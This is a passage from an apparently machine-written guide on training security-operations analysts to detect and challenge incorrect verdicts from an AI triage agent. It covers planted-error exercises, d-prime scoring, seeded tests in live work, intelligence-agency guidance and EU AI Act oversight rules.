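5. Get feedback immediately, including the true outcome and the record that settled it.

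Comparing the answers in steps 1 and 4 separates analysts who never recognised the attack from those who recognised it but then let the agent change their minds. The first group needs to learn more about attacks, and the second needs practice in disagreeing with the agent. The definition of good reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) covers both skills: telling correct AI advice from incorrect and acting on the difference.

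In most live work, analysts see the agent's verdict first, so some cases should start at step 2. Otherwise the exercise may overstate how well analysts resist a wrong verdict on the job.

The cases should cover every type of error, and at least half of the verdicts should be right.

| What is wrong | Example | What the analyst should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent closes an alert about failed logins, and the user had forgotten a password. | Confirm this with the user's record and accept the verdict. |
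| Invented evidence | The agent cites a change request that does not exist. | Look for the request in the ticket system. |
| Training-data bias | Across 12 alerts, the agent flags logins from one foreign office and clears identical logins from others. | Compare alerts that differ only in the country. |
| Data gap | The agent finds "no suspicious logins" after searching the wrong server. | Search the right one. |
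| Misplaced confidence | The agent states 95%, but only 85% of its past verdicts at that level were right. | Decide again using 85%. |
| Unreliable explanation | The agent credits a backup schedule, but gives the same verdict when the schedule says the opposite. | Ignore the explanation and judge the records. |
| Hidden assumption | The agent clears a program because it has a valid signature. | Find out what the program did when it ran. |
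| Not enough data | The logs for the hour in question no longer exist. | Leave the case open and name the missing log. |

In some of the cases with a bad explanation or too much confidence, the verdict should still be correct, so that analysts don't learn to reject a verdict whenever they find a flaw.

Each "not enough data" case needs a matching case in which the missing log is available, because otherwise an analyst could score well by leaving every case open. The unanswerable cases are also necessary, because analysts who train without them may learn to assume that every case has an answer, as happened to the small model that Bi and colleagues trained only on resolved investigations.

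### Writing errors that are worth finding

Planted errors that test a reviewer well are hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors planted in research papers, ten in each. The first errors written for the test were so basic that current models found them immediately. Better errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, the deleted sentence explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. In a SOC, the equivalent would be removing a search from the agent's investigation and leaving its conclusion unchanged.

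In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe designing a work test in which candidates use an AI assistant. They instructed the assistant to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, but it refused all five times and sometimes revealed the planted error by explaining why. They now use ordinary software to insert errors after the assistant has replied. A SOC can also insert errors by editing a saved report.

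If analysts can use a second AI, their scores may reflect that AI's ability instead of their own. When Peh and colleagues gave a model both a draft with errors and the source it came from, the model corrected every error in all 15 runs. Organisers can check for this by having the AI attempt each case alone. Five failures in a row show only that its success rate is probably below 45%. It takes 29 consecutive failures to show that the rate is probably below 10%.

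A case that the AI solves every time is a poor exercise for people, but finding one is useful because the SOC can have software apply the same check to live verdicts. Analysts can then train on the errors the software misses.

These results come from simulated candidates, and Peh and colleagues work for the institute that is developing the test as a commercial product. The calculation about repeated runs is standard statistics, so neither fact affects it.

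### Why counting caught errors is not enough

An analyst who rejects every verdict will catch every error, so the exercise has to measure how well the analyst tells wrong verdicts from right ones. This ability is called discrimination and is usually measured with d-prime (d′).

Imagine that each verdict makes the analyst more or less suspicious, and that the analyst challenges it when the suspicion passes some threshold. Wrong verdicts cause more suspicion on average. If suspicion follows a bell curve for both kinds of verdict, d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

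d′ = z(share of wrong verdicts challenged) − z(share of right verdicts challenged)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's benign verdicts challenged 54% of the wrong ones and 14% of the right ones, so their d′ was 0.10 − (−1.08), or 1.18. If a course then raised those rates to 80% and 40%, their d′ would be 0.84 − (−0.25), or 1.09.

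| | Wrong verdicts challenged | Right verdicts challenged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 54% | 14% | 1.18 |
| After the course | 80% | 40% | 1.09 |
| After a better course | 80% | 14% | 1.92 |
| Challenging half of all verdicts at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The first course made analysts more suspicious but no better at telling wrong verdicts from correct ones. It looks like a great success only if the score counts nothing but caught errors. If the analysts reviewed 9,410 benign verdicts, five of them wrong, they would catch 1.3 more attacks than before and make about 2,450 more needless challenges. At $50 per wasted investigation, each extra attack caught would cost about $94,000.

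That could still be worthwhile for a bank's payment system. Analysts can have a lower d′ without making worse decisions overall, because the best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. It also depends on whether the analysts or the AI are better at the task. A model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) implies that people should accept advice more readily when the AI is more accurate than they are. An exercise should therefore report both shares alongside d′.

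#### What d-prime adds to the phishing trial

The trial's control group worked without AI. It caught 83% of the attacks and called 35% of the harmless emails malicious, which gives a d′ of 1.34. The difference between 1.34 and 1.18 could easily be due to chance. The threshold changed much more, with analysts who saw a benign label needing more evidence before they called an email malicious. So they may have needed a reason to act on weaker suspicions more than lessons in recognising phishing.

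*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports a similar effect. People using different AI designs had similar overall accuracy, but those who received recommendations required less evidence for their decisions, and expertise in the subject did not prevent this.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos had a d′ of 1.13, close to that of the phishing analysts. They caught 44% of the planted errors and disputed 10% of the correct assessments. Two results are too few to establish a normal score, but a SOC whose analysts start near 1.1 has no reason to think they are unusually bad.

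#### Other things to record

Cases with missing data need their own score, which compares how often the analyst left them open with how often the analyst left complete cases open. The organiser should also note whether each challenge named the right problem, because an analyst can reject a wrong verdict for a bad reason.

Peh and colleagues record time but leave it out of the score, because a candidate who submits the AI's answer without reading it will always be the fastest. A SOC should report time next to the score, because an analyst who needs an hour to find each error has learned to find errors but is too slow for routine alerts.

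### How certain is one analyst's score?

Suppose an analyst reviews 20 wrong verdicts and 20 right ones, and challenges 11 of the wrong ones and three of the right ones. The analyst's measured d′ is about 1.1, but the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.9. An analyst at the low end can barely tell wrong verdicts from right ones, while one at the high end matches the result of the better course in the table.

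Small exercises can also produce an infinite d′, as when an analyst catches all five wrong verdicts. The standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of challenges and 1 to the number of verdicts, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

An organisation would need to test an analyst on about 120 wrong and 120 right verdicts before the course, and as many again after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 1.18 to 1.92. Even at two minutes a case, with no written challenge, each test would take eight hours.

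The organisation can instead pool its analysts' results. Twenty people who each review six wrong and six right verdicts before and after the course provide the same number of answers. Different analysts should receive different cases, or the result will depend too heavily on a few cases. Some analysts should also take both tests before the course, to show how much of the gain comes from practice alone.

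Pooling scores across analysts can show whether the course works, but not which analysts it helped. Individual scores are useful for feedback but too uncertain for decisions about promotion or dismissal.

### Seeded errors in live work

Analysts may be more alert in an exercise than on an ordinary shift, so an organisation can also test them on the job by placing seeded errors among the real verdicts. Many airports do something similar, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. Software adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags, because screeners miss more threats when threats are rare and get almost no feedback from real ones.

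Experiments suggest that the extra cases can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among shapes like an L. Only 10% of the ordinary images contained a T. When the researchers added 50 images with feedback, at least half of which contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images. Their false alarms didn't increase, but they took about 8% longer to decide that an image had no T.

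In later experiments, the students improved mainly at finding the kind of target that appeared in the extra images. If a SOC seeds only phishing errors, its analysts may therefore improve only at finding those errors. Becker and colleagues also found that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone.

The effect may be much weaker in a SOC. One image in six was extra, a far higher rate than a working team could sustain, and finding a T is much simpler than investigating an alert. At one seeded error a week, an analyst would see about 50 a year. If they caught 27, their true catch rate could be between about 40% and 67%.

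Fifty seeded errors a year would also outnumber the 12 real ones by about four to one. An analyst who finds an attack might then assume that it is another test. The programme needs safeguards against this and other kinds of harm:

- **Use copies of closed cases.** Never reverse the verdict on a live alert, because an analyst who accepts it will close a real attack.
- **Reveal the test as soon as the analyst answers.** This has to happen before anyone isolates a machine or telephones a customer. Until then, analysts should treat every attack as real.
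- **Label the records behind the scenes.** The case needs log entries that the analyst can search, but they must not mislead other investigations or enter the agent's training data.
- **Give two people the full list of tests.** If only one person has it and is away, a colleague may spend the night responding to an attack that never happened.
- **Tell staff that the programme exists and what it is for.** Airport screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take more training, which is a reasonable consequence for a SOC to copy.
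- **Stop during a serious incident.**

### Official recommendations and rules

In a June 2026 article in the CIA's journal, Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University made five recommendations to US intelligence agencies. They are Pfaff's own views, and the article reports no test of any of them, but other evidence bears on each.

| Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Label what AI contributed and describe the prompts | No trial, but it might have told West Midlands Police's senior officers where the false match came from. |
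| Require dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques | Mixed. Sincere dissenters did better than assigned ones, and training in competing hypotheses did not improve accuracy. |
| Use several AI models along with human judgment | Some. Ratings from three other models helped doctors given flawed advice. |
| Train analysts in AI's limitations | Depends on the training. Experience of errors has better support than warnings. |
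| Audit the cases in which AI led to mistakes | No trial, but exercises need cases with known outcomes, and audits provide them. |

US rules on AI in intelligence include sensible requirements for models and senior officials, but a well-tested model can still mislead an analyst who has never practised disagreeing with it. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the agencies' directive on AI, requires each agency's chief AI officer to understand how to reduce unintended bias. The Director of National Intelligence signed the directive on 17 January 2025, and ODNI has since amended it. A separate statute, which PolicyRisk's *Title 50* summarises, requires the Director to set minimum standards for evaluating and monitoring models and for deciding when to retrain or retire them.

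Agencies may have little time to prepare their reviewers. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the memo also directs the FBI and ODNI to build close relationships with leading AI companies.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a general duty on training and stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. The general duty covers every organisation that provides or uses AI, and originally required each one to ensure that its staff had enough "AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this requirement in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable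 now* (2026).

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can override them and stay aware of automation bias. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules do not apply yet.

| Rule | Applies from |
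|---|---|
| Support for AI literacy, for any AI system | 2 February 2025, in its weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Human oversight of high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as remote face recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems already in use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Many SOC tools will probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Act treats safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* says that components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count. The Act also excludes systems used only for national security, so it will not cover much of intelligence agencies' work.

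Police face recognition is subject to the strictest rule. At least two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police where it considers the requirement disproportionate. The second person should compare the faces without knowing the first person's answer.

The duty to make people aware of automation bias has the weakest support, because there is little evidence that warnings alone work. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the duty is hard to enforce and that the law's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Exercises that contain real errors have better evidence behind them than a lecture on bias, and an organisation could use them to satisfy the literacy duty.

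### How juniors learn when AI does the routine cases

Junior analysts have usually learned what normal activity looks like by repeatedly working through the same kinds of harmless alerts and simple attacks. Zorz (2026) points out in *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* that AI is taking over this work.

Swimlane, a company that sells security automation, surveyed 500 security staff in the United States and Britain whose organisations already use AI. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*, reports that 24% said AI had limited their ability to build skills, and 47% expected the profession to become harder to enter, mostly because employers would ask more of beginners. Managers who judge by morale may miss the problem, because job satisfaction had improved for 91% of those who felt held back and 92% of those who felt AI had helped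 them learn.

In the same survey, 92% of respondents were confident that they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. The professionals in Microsoft's trial missed 46% of the attacks labelled benign. Both figures can be true, since a person can spot some errors and miss many others, but a SOC should not accept confidence as proof of skill. The survey also didn't test anyone's skills, so it cannot show whether those skills have declined.

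Pfaff expects a similar loss in intelligence agencies, where AI may replace some of the discussion between junior analysts and their mentors. The loss matters because some of what analysts need to know is not written down. For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) placed two doctoral students in a multinational company's SOC for six months. The students learned how the team worked by doing the same tasks as the analysts, mostly through calls and shared screens because everyone worked remotely. Newcomers can evidently pick up unwritten knowledge this way, even remotely, although nobody measured whether the students became good at triage.

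A SOC can preserve some of this practice by giving each junior analyst five randomly chosen alerts a day to decide before seeing the agent's verdict. At three minutes each, the alerts take about 3% of an eight-hour shift. A senior analyst can then discuss with the junior any alerts on which the junior and the agent disagreed.

The five daily alerts will mainly teach juniors what harmless activity looks like. If 1% of alerts are attacks, a junior will see only 11 or 12 attacks a year this way, so the other examples of attacks have to come from the closed cases.

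### What the exercises cost and how they age

An analyst who does 24 ten-minute cases a quarter spends 16 hours a year on training, which costs $960 at $60 an hour, plus the time to write the cases. If there are 12 wrong verdicts a year and each missed attack costs $5,000, training that raises the analyst's chance of catching a wrong verdict by ten percentage points would save about $6,000 a year.

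A small rise in suspicion would wipe out that gain. The same analyst reads about 23,000 benign verdicts a year, so challenging one percentage point more of the correct ones adds 230 wasted investigations, costing $11,500. Exercises could easily have this effect, because they contain far more errors than real work does. Organisers should tell analysts the real error rate and track how often they challenge verdicts in the weeks after a session. Selecting live verdicts for review based on risk also limits needless challenges.

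Exercises go out of date when the model changes, and sometimes when the case does. In one task used by Peh and colleagues, the model made a particular mistake in nine of ten runs. After they added six facts that made no difference to the human part of the task, the model made the mistake in four of ten. They recommend retesting every task whenever the model changes.

A SOC can do this by running its closed cases through the updated agent and collecting the new mistakes. At AIDA's cost of 11 cents an alert, 500 cases would cost $55, though somebody still has to read the verdicts that differ. Cases that teach analysts to open a cited record or check which logs the agent searched will stay useful longer than cases about one model's weakness. The SOC should not retire the model-specific cases too quickly either, because an updated agent that gets a case right five times in a row could still get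 it wrong up to 45% of the time.
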